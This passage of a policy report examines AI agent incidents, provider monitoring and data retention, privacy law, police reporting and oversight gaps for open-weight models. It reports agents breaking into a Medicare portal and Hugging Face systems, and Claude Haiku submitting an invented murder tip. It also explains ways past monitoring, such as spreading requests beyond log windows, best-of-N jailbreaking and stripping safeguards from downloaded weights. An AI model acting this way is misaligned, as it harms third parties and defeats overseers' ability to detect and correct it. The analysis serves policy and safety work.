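### Days in one case, months in others

Hugging Face learned who had attacked it within about nine days of the first break-in. Two other incidents from the same summer took much longer to come to light.

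On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Like the agents in the Hugging Face case, it was internal and lacked the usual safeguards. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

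Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a search of billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the public tip-off address of Services Australia, the responsible agency. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email.

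Anthropic's case was less serious but took about as long. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a site where people can send Philadelphia's police information about unsolved murders, it submitted an invented tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) recounts that the model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, although the page did not describe a suspect. Anthropic disclosed the episode on 9 October. The police criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

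| | Agent's action | Company finds it | Company tells those affected | Delay from action to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 20 July | 7 to 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 days |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | Within the following two months or so | About two months after the tip | About two months |

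The delays have different causes. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in, and better monitoring might have cut that to minutes. At least 29 more days passed between OpenAI's internal record and its email. No classifier would have shortened this second delay, because the company had to decide whom to tell and when, and it then wrote to a general inbox. A named contact on each side and a deadline for giving notice could have saved about a month, and they would cost much less than a new monitoring system.

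The false tip shows how hard it is to write rules for an agent in advance. Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. A check for forbidden tool calls would have let the tip through, because submitting a form was allowed and was harmless on most of the pages Claude visited. Catching it would have required recognizing that people who receive a tip about a murder may act on it, and that Claude had no information to give.

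In two of the three cases, the recipient's defences flagged the activity before the AI company noticed it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems, and the police system marked the tip as spam. Neither recipient could tell at first that an AI company's agent was responsible, so a quick way to ask the main providers whether the agent was theirs might have shortened both delays. Once Hugging Face and OpenAI compared their evidence on 20 July, they connected their investigations in less than a day.

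All three incidents happened during the companies' own testing or research, where monitoring was weaker than for customers. OpenAI later found that agents in the hacking test were more than a hundred times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT's users get. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its hacking-test incidents unlikely in ordinary use. This is reassuring about accidents, but less so about customers who deliberately instruct an agent to do harm.

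According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic responded to the October findings by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". A company can cut off access for its own tests if it accepts some delay. It could hardly do so for customers whose agents book flights and pay invoices, so it has to find the harmful task among millions of others and stop only that one.

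## What monitoring reveals about the people who use agents

To find one harmful task among millions, a provider has to screen the harmless ones too, and it often keeps a record of them. Unlike a report of training compute, such a record can reveal details of people's private lives. An agent's log may contain its user's letters, test results, bank balance and travel plans. It can also contain other people's writing. If an agent searches an inbox for a hotel confirmation, the log may include a friend's message about a divorce, even though the friend never agreed to any AI company's terms.

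Ansari finds the law on monitoring inference less developed than the technology for it.

### What metadata gives away

Leaving out the content protects people less than one might expect. Suppose a provider keeps only the time, the tool and the number of tokens for each step, and one account's agent makes these calls in a week:

| Time | Tool | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 07:52 | Cancer clinic: book appointment | 900 |
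| Wednesday 22:15 | Health insurer: open policy documents | 48,000 |
| Thursday 12:40 | Employer's staff portal: open rules on leave | 6,000 |
| Thursday 23:31 | Will-writing service: start a draft | 3,000 |

Most readers would conclude that the user has cancer and is afraid of dying, though the table contains nothing the user wrote. They might be wrong, because the user could be arranging all this for a parent. Reading the content would correct that mistake. A log of metadata alone can therefore reveal a user's illness, or lead readers to believe the user has an illness that someone else has.

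A provider could record "web page opened" without the name of the site. That would hide the clinic, but it would also prevent the provider from identifying which agents had visited a malicious page.

The content of a user's requests also reveals the reasons behind them. Flanagan compares knowing that someone looked at several airline websites with knowing that they asked their agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs only a small part of this information, but the model provider receives all of it.

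### What the providers keep

OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may include prompts, responses and classifier results. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, but can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people.

Anthropic does not keep the content of API conversations by default for most models, according to its *API and data retention*. The exceptions are its most capable models, which its *Covered Models* lists as Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, versions 5 to 5.2. Anthropic requires at least 30 days' retention for these models, even when customers use them through another company's cloud.

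What Google stores depends on the service. It keeps developers' Gemini API prompts and outputs for 55 days, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. On its cloud platform, Google logs prompts to most Gemini models only when a classifier detects suspicious activity, but it logs everything sent to the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models.

| Service | Content kept for abuse monitoring | How long | Who can avoid it |
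|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Customers OpenAI approves |
| Anthropic API, most models | None by default; flagged sessions | Up to 2 years if flagged | No exemption for flagged sessions |
| Claude Fable and Mythos | All prompts and outputs | At least 30 days | Some business customers, temporarily, for Fable only |
| Gemini API | Prompts, context and outputs | 55 days | No exemption listed |
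| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | Prompts linked to suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Customers with a negotiated master agreement |
| Google Cloud, leading Anthropic and OpenAI models | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Projects the model's developer approves |

Zero data retention (ZDR) is an arrangement for businesses in which the provider stores neither prompts nor responses after answering a request. OpenAI does not offer it to people on ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), and Anthropic's consumer plans exclude it too. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump in their breast therefore cannot get the protection that a bank can get for its merger plans.

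ZDR also fits agents badly because an agent needs its history to continue a task. OpenAI's endpoint for agents is not eligible for ZDR. Transcripts from Anthropic's managed agents remain until the customer deletes them, unless the customer hosts the agents itself. Google's Deep Research agent stores prompts and search results for seven days. Customers can delete a session early but cannot turn off storage, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Even with ZDR, Google still records token counts and response times for OpenAI's models.

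Companies also keep these records for reasons other than abuse monitoring. Anthropic's Compliance API lets organisations retrieve records of their staff's use of Claude, including transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code sessions on users' machines. Anthropic stores these transcripts for six years by default. If an employee asks a work agent about a rash or a job offer from a rival, the record may still exist after they leave the company.

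### What a provider misses when it deletes

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what checking requests one at a time can miss. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and later asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question might come from a student, but together they could be preparation for an attack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a similar concern about "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt and hopes that one gets through. A provider that keeps no record of the attempts cannot see that they are connected.

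An attacker can avoid having a whole plan in a thirty-day log by spreading it over a longer period. If someone sends one part every ten days, the log never holds more than three or four parts at a time. Thirty days can also be too short for investigations. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal. It still had the records because the agent was internal. If the agent had belonged to an ordinary API customer and raised no alarm, the default rule would have deleted the evidence before anyone looked.

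Anthropic imposed its 30-day rule in June 2026 and wrote in a risk report that it expected the decision to be "unpopular with customers". Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the models difficult to use under it. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the compromise Anthropic offered in response. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of that data for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials, and sends any warning to the customer's staff. Some customers can use Fable with ZDR until the system is ready.

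OpenAI's equivalent is Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems look for patterns across a customer's stored conversations and send OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI's staff cannot read even the flagged text. One exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review and must report if they appear to be genuine. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models, after written notice. Its staff may then read content that classifiers flag if OpenAI considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

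Both designs work best when the customer is honest and the danger comes from a thief or an employee. A bank that learns of a stolen API key will want to act on the warning. A front company set up to commit fraud would receive warnings about itself, so the provider still needs its own signal and the power to close the account, as OpenAI's design allows. If the software wrongly flags a hospital, an appeal is also awkward, because OpenAI cannot check the text itself and the hospital may have to hand over the confidential records that it chose ZDR to protect.

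### Ways to see less

A provider that does keep content can store it apart from the names of the people it concerns. Its software replaces each account name with a random code, and a separate team holds the list that matches codes to people. A reviewer can then recognise a false invoice without knowing who sent it. The software can also replace each payment card number with a code, which shows when two accounts use the same card without revealing the number. The main weakness is that the text itself can identify people, since an email usually includes its author's name.

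Another option is to let staff open a record only after a flag. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read conversations retained under the 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, for example after an automated flag, and a log that they cannot alter records each time they do. How much privacy this gives depends on how often the software is wrong. In the example with 10 million tasks a day, two checks in a row still sent about 100 harmless tasks to reviewers daily. If the provider kept each of those for two years, it would build up an archive of

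100 × 730 = 73,000

harmless tasks, most of them probably on sensitive subjects, because those are the subjects that set off classifiers.

A warrant is a stricter condition because an independent judge has to agree that there is reason to look. Police can seek one only after something has made them suspicious, so a system that opened records only on a warrant could help them solve crimes they already knew about but would rarely lead them to others.

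Aggregate analysis shows patterns of use without showing individuals. Anthropic introduced a system for this, Clio, in 2024. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, a model writes a title and description for each group, and the system discards groups that are too small. A further check looks for any remaining private details. Analysts can then see, for instance, that many people use Claude to debug websites, without reading anyone's conversation.

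The minimum group size that protects individuals also hides rare harm. If a group needs at least 100 accounts, analysts could notice a fraud operation that uses thousands, but they would never see one person planning a poisoning. Clio is therefore better suited to studying how people use agents in general and finding large coordinated campaigns. It also cannot analyse conversations that the provider has already deleted.

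Running the classifier inside the sealed-off hardware used for attestation, and letting only its verdict leave, could reduce exposure further. If the provider published the classifier's fingerprint, customers could confirm which version was processing their data, and would notice if a government had pressed the provider to add a search for, say, union organisers. But nobody outside could examine a doubtful case. Publishing the classifier itself would show customers what it searched for, but it would also help attackers practise against it. The classifier would also clear a fraud that its designers had not thought of, and no record of it would be kept.

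### Identifiers that follow their owner

An identifier that helps an airline trace a faulty booking could also help advertisers track the traveller. If an agent gives the same number to an airline, a pharmacy and a job board, any two of them can compare records and discover that they share a customer. Cookies already allow something similar in web browsers, but people can delete cookies more easily than they can discard an identifier that sites require before dealing with an agent. Flanagan is particularly concerned that services could link a person's activities this way, even if the identifier names only the software.

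Pseudonymous credentials solve part of the problem. In one design, the agent's software combines a secret key with each site's name to calculate a different number for each site. The pharmacy always sees the same number, so it can recognise a returning customer or ban a dishonest one. The airline sees a different number, and neither company can work out that the two numbers belong to the same customer. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a trusted organisation approved the holder of the secret key, without identifying the holder.

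The pseudonyms that protect honest users also help dishonest ones. A fraudster banned by a pharmacy can go to an airline with a clean record. The police can trace a pseudonym to a person only if some organisation has kept the keys that link them. A court could order that organisation to reveal a name, but the keys would also be a target for thieves and for governments acting without a court order.

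Even perfect cryptography doesn't hide what the agent does. Suppose one customer in 50 flies from a certain airport, one in 100 needs a certain kind of medical assistance, one in 20 uses a certain agent, and one in 24 books at a certain hour. If these facts are independent, the share of customers who match all four is

1/50 × 1/100 × 1/20 × 1/24 = 1 in 2.4 million.

Among a million customers, that combination would often belong to one person. A card number or home address identifies the person immediately. Pseudonyms are therefore most useful while an agent is searching and comparing prices, and much less useful once it has paid for something and had it delivered.

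### What the law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British version apply to any log about identifiable people. Under the principle of data minimisation, a company may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Related rules limit reuse for other purposes and require the company to delete the data when it no longer needs it. The law still applies to a log that replaces names with codes if someone can reverse the codes. These rules do not forbid monitoring for abuse, but a provider must be able to explain why it needs 30 days of records when seven might be enough, or the full text when a score might be enough.

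In a January 2026 report, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), worried that agents would collect and keep information "just because it might be useful in the future", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin. People who design activity logs are tempted to do the same, because they cannot know in advance which details an investigator will want.

In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep metadata about all their customers for between six months and two years. A law that required companies to log every action of every agent could meet the same objection, because it would also record everyone who uses agents. The AI Act's requirement to keep logs for at least six months is easier to defend because it covers only high-risk systems and data protection law can override it.

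In October 2026 the ICO said it had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. It was responding to reports that agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems such as Hugging Face's, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO also asked developers, deployers and privacy experts how organisations manage these risks. Their responses were due by 20 November and will inform guidance and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026).

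The enquiries show that privacy can also be a reason to monitor agents. An agent that breaks into a health database threatens the privacy of patients who may never have used AI, and the company that runs the agent may need detailed logs to find out whose records it took. A regulator could reasonably criticise some companies for keeping too few records of what their agents do, even while it criticises others for keeping too much data about their users.

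In the United States, the privacy of an agent's logs depends largely on whether the police need a warrant to get them. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people have no constitutional right to privacy in their bank records or the telephone numbers they dial, because they have given this information to a company. This is known as the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court declined to extend it to a week or more of location records from a mobile phone, which can reveal a great deal about someone's life. An agent's log is more like those location records than a list of dialled numbers, but courts may not treat it that way.

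The Stored Communications Act of 1986 adds some protection. Where it applies, investigators generally need a warrant for the content of messages, but can get account details and much other metadata with a subpoena or a less demanding court order. Congress wrote it with email and remote data storage in mind, and how it applies to AI agents is uncertain. If courts applied the same distinction between content and metadata to agents, the table about the cancer clinic would have weaker protection than the conversation behind it.

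The constitutional limits on searches apply to the government, so a company can generally screen its own service without a warrant. If a law required providers to search every customer's activity for crime, defendants could argue that the companies were acting for the police and ask courts to exclude the evidence. The federal law on child sexual abuse material avoids this problem by requiring providers to report what they find without requiring them to look for it. Legislators who want to make monitoring of agents mandatory would face the same problem.

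A court can order a company to keep data it has promised to delete. In 2025, during a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because it had not stored their data.

### When a provider tells the police

In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June, after its abuse detection flagged conversations about violence. Staff considered telling the Canadian police, but the company decided the account did not meet its standard for doing so, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

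After the attack, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its reporting criteria more flexible and would have reported the account under the new ones. It also said that the attacker had opened a second account, which it discovered only after the police released the attacker's name. The case involved a chatbot, but providers that monitor agents will face the same decision about whether to report a user, often with more evidence, since an agent may have begun to order materials for an attack.

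Those who favour more reporting can point out that OpenAI had a warning that perhaps nobody else had, and that its ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. Other professions accept limits on confidentiality. In California, for example, psychotherapists have had a duty since a 1976 court decision to take steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. A company that reads conversations closely enough to ban someone for violent content can hardly claim that it would be improper to judge how dangerous that person is.

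The comparison with therapists also shows why civil-liberties advocates worry. A therapist knows the patient, can ask what a remark meant, and rarely makes such a decision. A provider judges text from strangers, some of whom are writing crime novels or describing intrusive thoughts they would never act on. Because attacks are so rare, even careful criteria will mostly pick out people who were not going to hurt anyone. A false alarm may bring armed police to the door of someone in a mental health crisis. If people expect that, those who most need to talk about violent or suicidal thoughts may stop doing so, and the provider would no longer see the warning signs. Governments that treat protest or abortion as a crime could also use a reporting channel built for threats of murder.

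The objections are strongest against vague criteria and automatic reports that no person has read, and much weaker when a trained reviewer finds a named target, a stated intention and signs of preparation. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets the providers it covers disclose messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. Each company must decide what counts as an emergency, and outsiders cannot judge its decisions unless it publishes its criteria, the number of reports it makes and how many the police found to be justified.

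## Open-weight models that run outside any provider

A provider can warn the police about a conversation only if the conversation passed through its service. Some developers publish a model's parameters, also called weights, as files that anyone can download. People with the files and suitable hardware can run the model without a provider.

Suppose the fraudster who sends false invoices switches from a commercial service to a downloaded open-weight model. No provider then has an account to check, link to others or close, and none logs the instructions or screens the emails before the agent sends them. If the developer learns of the fraud, it cannot disable the fraudster's copy. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, developers lose these options permanently on release, since people can copy the files and run them on private systems. The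 EU's duty to report serious incidents also covers open models with systemic risk, but a developer without logs has to hear of incidents from victims or the press.

### Why built-in safeguards come off

If a developer shipped monitoring software with the weights, such as code that reports every tool call to the developer, whoever runs the model could delete that code, block its internet connection, or load the weights into a program that never contained it. This is possible because the weights are only numbers, which a separate program loads and uses to do the arithmetic, and several such programs are free and open-source. Encrypting the weights so that they run only on approved hardware would prevent these workarounds, but outsiders could then no longer inspect or modify the model, which is most of what makes it open.

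Refusals of harmful requests that are trained into a model last longer, because they are part of the weights. The French company Mistral reports that its Mistral Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. About one request in 30 still succeeds, and an attacker with a private copy can keep rephrasing a request without a provider noticing. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. People with the weights can also often undo refusal training by training the model further. Ansari notes that this removes controls inside the model, but that controls a platform runs around it can survive.

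Developers can also leave knowledge out of a model's training, which takes more work to undo than a refusal. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from part of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to publish the weights. The model's score on Moonshot's own test of writing exploits fell only from 90.5 to 81.0 percent, probably because breaking software takes many of the same skills as writing it.

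### Hosted, rented and privately owned

The activity outsiders can still observe depends on whose machines run the model. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which runs them on its own chips and sells access through an API. Others install the model themselves, either on chips rented from a cloud company or on their own hardware.

| | Hosted model on a commercial API | Rented chips in a cloud | Privately owned hardware |
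|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see prompts, reasoning and tool calls | The hosting company | Normally only the customer | Only the owner |
| What other companies can see | The host's cloud company sees one large customer | The cloud company sees the customer's identity, chip-hours, power use and network traffic | The internet provider sees which addresses the machine contacts and how much data it sends |
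| Who can stop the agent | The host, by closing the account | The cloud company, by shutting down the machines | Nobody remotely, except by cutting off its internet access |
| What the model's developer sees | Nothing, unless it is also the host | Nothing | Nothing |

A hosting company can do everything that the provider of a closed model can, including verifying customers, keeping logs, running classifiers and closing accounts. A lot of activity passes through such companies. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, one of the hosts, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Competition weakens these controls, because any company with enough chips can offer the same model, and a user whom one host bans can move to another with looser checks.

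A cloud company that rents out chips may have to verify the customer's identity, but it normally doesn't inspect what the customer's programs do. Its records look much the same whether the customer uses eight chips to run a fraud operation or to summarise a hospital's notes.

Outsiders see least when an agent runs on privately owned hardware, though an honest owner sees more than any API customer. A bank that runs an open model on its own server can keep the full reasoning trace, which closed providers often hide. It can also read the model's activations and so install probes, which API customers cannot do. Companies that want to monitor their own agents can therefore use open weights without losing any ability to do so, but if an owner chooses not to monitor its agents, regulators and providers cannot do it instead.

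### A trillion parameters in one server

Private use would matter less if it required a data centre. The main constraint is memory, because all the parameters have to be quickly available even if the model uses only some of them for each token. Developers often store parameters as 16-bit numbers, but rounding them to 4 bits usually costs little quality. For a model with a trillion parameters,

10¹² parameters × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 5 × 10¹¹ bytes = 500 gigabytes.

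A standard AI server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total. The model fits in that memory, with 140 gigabytes left for the text its agents are working on.

Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. Mistral trained the trillion-parameter Large 4 on 4,000 Nvidia chips for about two months, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Running a copy takes eight chips. If each chip drew as much power as those in the 25-megawatt cluster described earlier, a server with eight chips would draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as a powerful electric shower.

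| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits each | What can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Three eight-chip servers |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | One eight-chip server |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 121 billion | 60 GB | One data-centre chip |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion | 15 GB | A desktop machine |

The two smaller models come from Nvidia. The cloud company Lambda lists a single B200 chip as the minimum for the 4-bit version of Nemotron 3 Super. vLLM's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano 30B A3B BF16*, a guide to running the smaller of the two, lists Nvidia's desktop AI computer as a supported machine.

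One server can also support many agents. Mistral Large 4 uses 49 billion of its parameters per token, so a million tokens take about 10¹⁷ FLOP. At 35 percent of peak speed, eight H100s could process about 2,400 tasks a day, each a million tokens long. That is an upper limit, because each agent's history takes up some of the spare memory, but even a tenth as many tasks would be enough for a busy fraud operation.

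### How far behind are they?

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights in early November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Mistral had released Large 4's weights a few days earlier, after three weeks of extra training, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December.

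*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when its weights came out, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Using a different index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

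For hacking, the gap seems wider. In mid-2026 AISI put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated 6 to 7 months for Zhipu's GLM-5.3. The two studies used different tests, so the later figure does not show that the gap has widened again. A reasonable current estimate is 3 to 6 months for general ability and about 6 months for hacking. Laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap to the best existing model is larger.

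Open models look weaker on agents' long tasks. Amazon (2026) published scores for all three alongside closed models. "AI SWE" and "Ultra Long Horizon" are Amazon's private tests, which it keeps out of training data.

| Test (percent solved) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | GPT-5.5 (closed, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 75.2 | 69.2 |
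| Terminal-Bench 4.0, public | 63.3 | 46.2 | 30.1 | 65.2 | 13.1 |
| AI SWE, private | 58.6 | 65.4 | 39.4 | 78.7 | 55.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon, private | 13.1 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 72.6 | 7.3 |

K3.1 Pro beats the best closed model in the table on DeepSWE but solves less than a fifth as many of the longest tasks. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, intentionally or not. Amazon benefits from private tests that rank Ergo first among open models, but it has no reason to exaggerate how far Ergo trails Fable. Scores also vary with the test setup. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7 percent for K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, close to Amazon's figure, but Mistral reports 41 percent for Large 4, where Amazon measured 30.

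Results from real use agree with those from the private tests. K3.1 Pro came first among open models and 13th overall on Agent Arena, which ranks models based on users' own agent sessions, according to 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

Open models can score far below closed ones and still be only a short time behind. GPT-5.5, one of the leading closed models in April, solved 7 percent of Amazon's longest tasks, narrowly fewer than any of the three open models. Closed models have since improved so fast that Ergo looks weak next to Fable, but Ergo can already do long tasks that hardly any model could do in the spring. For monitoring, the delay matters more than the ranking because it indicates how soon people will be able to do unobserved what only a provider's customers can do today.

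### Does the cost of running them keep people out?

Ord argued in the Forethought essay that inference scaling would make open weights less important. The developer has already paid for the capability that comes from training, but users must pay for long reasoning on every task. A downloaded model is therefore less useful and less dangerous if few people can afford to run it at full strength.

Kimi K3, the model on which K3.1 Pro is based, seems to bear this out only in part. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips, a setup meant for serving users at good speed. *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026) puts the cost at more than 17 million yuan, well over $2 million, and the power draw at nearly 45 kilowatts. But *Homelabber’s second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s* (Downing, 2026) describes a hobbyist who got K3 running on a home-built machine with two gaming graphics cards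 and a lot of cheaper memory. It produced 3.11 tokens a second, so writing 100,000 tokens would take about nine hours. This is too slow for most agents, though perhaps not for someone with one important job and plenty of time.

But users don't need to own the hardware. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, a third less than for K3, which came out only three months before. An agent that reads 900,000 tokens and writes 100,000 would cost

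0.9 × $2 + 0.1 × $10 = $2.80.

Large inference budgets are affordable too. AISI estimates that a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with the closed models used for comparison. GLM-5.2 completed about 11 of the 32 steps on average, roughly as many as Claude Opus 4.5, one of those closed models. DeepSeek V4-Pro completed fewer.

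Ord's argument therefore holds more for large-scale use than for access. Running tens of thousands of agents around the clock takes a great deal of hardware even if the weights are free, but a single successful attack may need only a few hundred dollars' worth of computation. The cost of hardware also pushes users of the largest models towards hosting companies, which can monitor them, an effect Ord's essay doesn't discuss. Running these models privately costs more, but at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, renting an eight-chip server costs $480 a day, which would not deter an organised gang.

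Running a capable agent in secret also gets easier as small models improve. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems from a year or less earlier. If that pattern has held, an agent on a gaming computer will soon be able to do much of what leading closed models could do in late 2025.

### What others can still observe

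Cloud companies remain useful for finding large operations but are less useful for finding small ones. An eight-chip server has about 1 percent of the computing power that triggers the November 2026 export rule, and a customer could rent several servers under different names.

Chip sales records show who bought the hardware but not what it runs. Ansari notes that US export controls depend on checking who uses a chip after its sale and on detecting resale through other countries, but do not themselves provide a way to do either. Sales records could help investigators find someone assembling hundreds of chips, though they cannot help with gaming cards that shops sold years ago. Infrared satellites can find an undeclared data centre by its heat, but not a server in a back office.

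Monitoring agents through the services they use is more promising, because it does not depend on the model or its developer. The fraudster's invoices still have to go through an email provider, and the money has to reach an account whose holder the bank has identified. The bank can freeze a suspicious payment whether Claude, Kimi or a person wrote the invoice. Websites can demand credentials and slow down agents that have none.

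Each of these services sees only part of the activity. The email provider sees thousands of similar messages but can't tell whether the work they bill for was done. The bank sees only payments of ordinary size. The victims could recognize that they owe nothing, but they may not notice for weeks. If the email provider reported the burst of messages to the bank, the bank could hold the payments while it checked with the payers. The two companies would have to share customer data, which would raise some of the same privacy problems as a provider's log.

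Other harms leave no trace at a service before the damage is done. Firefox's source code is public, so when its developers fix a security flaw, anyone can find the flaw by comparing the old and new code before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and that a victim would have had to click only once. The agent needs only public code and a browser to test on. A classifier on a hosted service might flag the work, but if the model ran on private hardware, nobody else would see it before the first attack, and the best protection would be to send out updates sooner after each fix.

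### Which models should developers release?

The argument for holding back some models is that nobody can undo a release. The provider of a closed model that turns out to be dangerous can add a classifier, restrict access or switch the model off, but a dangerous open model remains a danger for as long as copies of it exist. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic, Papadatos, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" and argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. The article adds that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing models' hacking abilities reportedly covers only closed models, even though their providers can still intervene after release.

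Supporters of open models can point to benefits that providers can't easily match. A hospital that runs a model on its own server sends no patient records to an AI company, so it need not worry that the company will keep them for 30 days or that a reviewer will open a flagged file. A downloaded model also keeps working if a provider decides to disable its models. Legion LegalTech lost Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks when Anthropic disabled it for all customers in June 2026. AISI itself uses open weights for safety research that requires looking inside a model.

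Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of open models being used where companies see little profit. A Māori broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. East African farmers can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal. Open models can also help defenders, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 against the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated.

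Many of these benefits do not require the most capable models. A program that recognises cassava disease cannot hack, so a limit on the few models with the strongest hacking skills would not affect it. The hospital and the law firm could lose more, because they want a model that is good at long, difficult work, and Moonshot's experience suggests that a developer cannot easily remove hacking skill while keeping the model's other skills. The case for restriction is therefore strongest for models that would give attackers substantial new abilities, and weak for those that only match what people can already download.

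A delay is less drastic than a ban. Mistral let developers, security experts and government authorities test Large 4 for three weeks before releasing the weights. If a model could find flaws in widely used software, a delay of several months would give maintainers time to find and fix many of them first. But restrictions in one country would not stop releases elsewhere. The strongest open-weight model is Chinese, and by Raschka's measure the best American one is about three months behind it. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would have stopped Ergo but not K3.1 Pro, which people around the world, including American fraudsters, could have kept downloading.

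## Ways to combine training thresholds with activity monitoring

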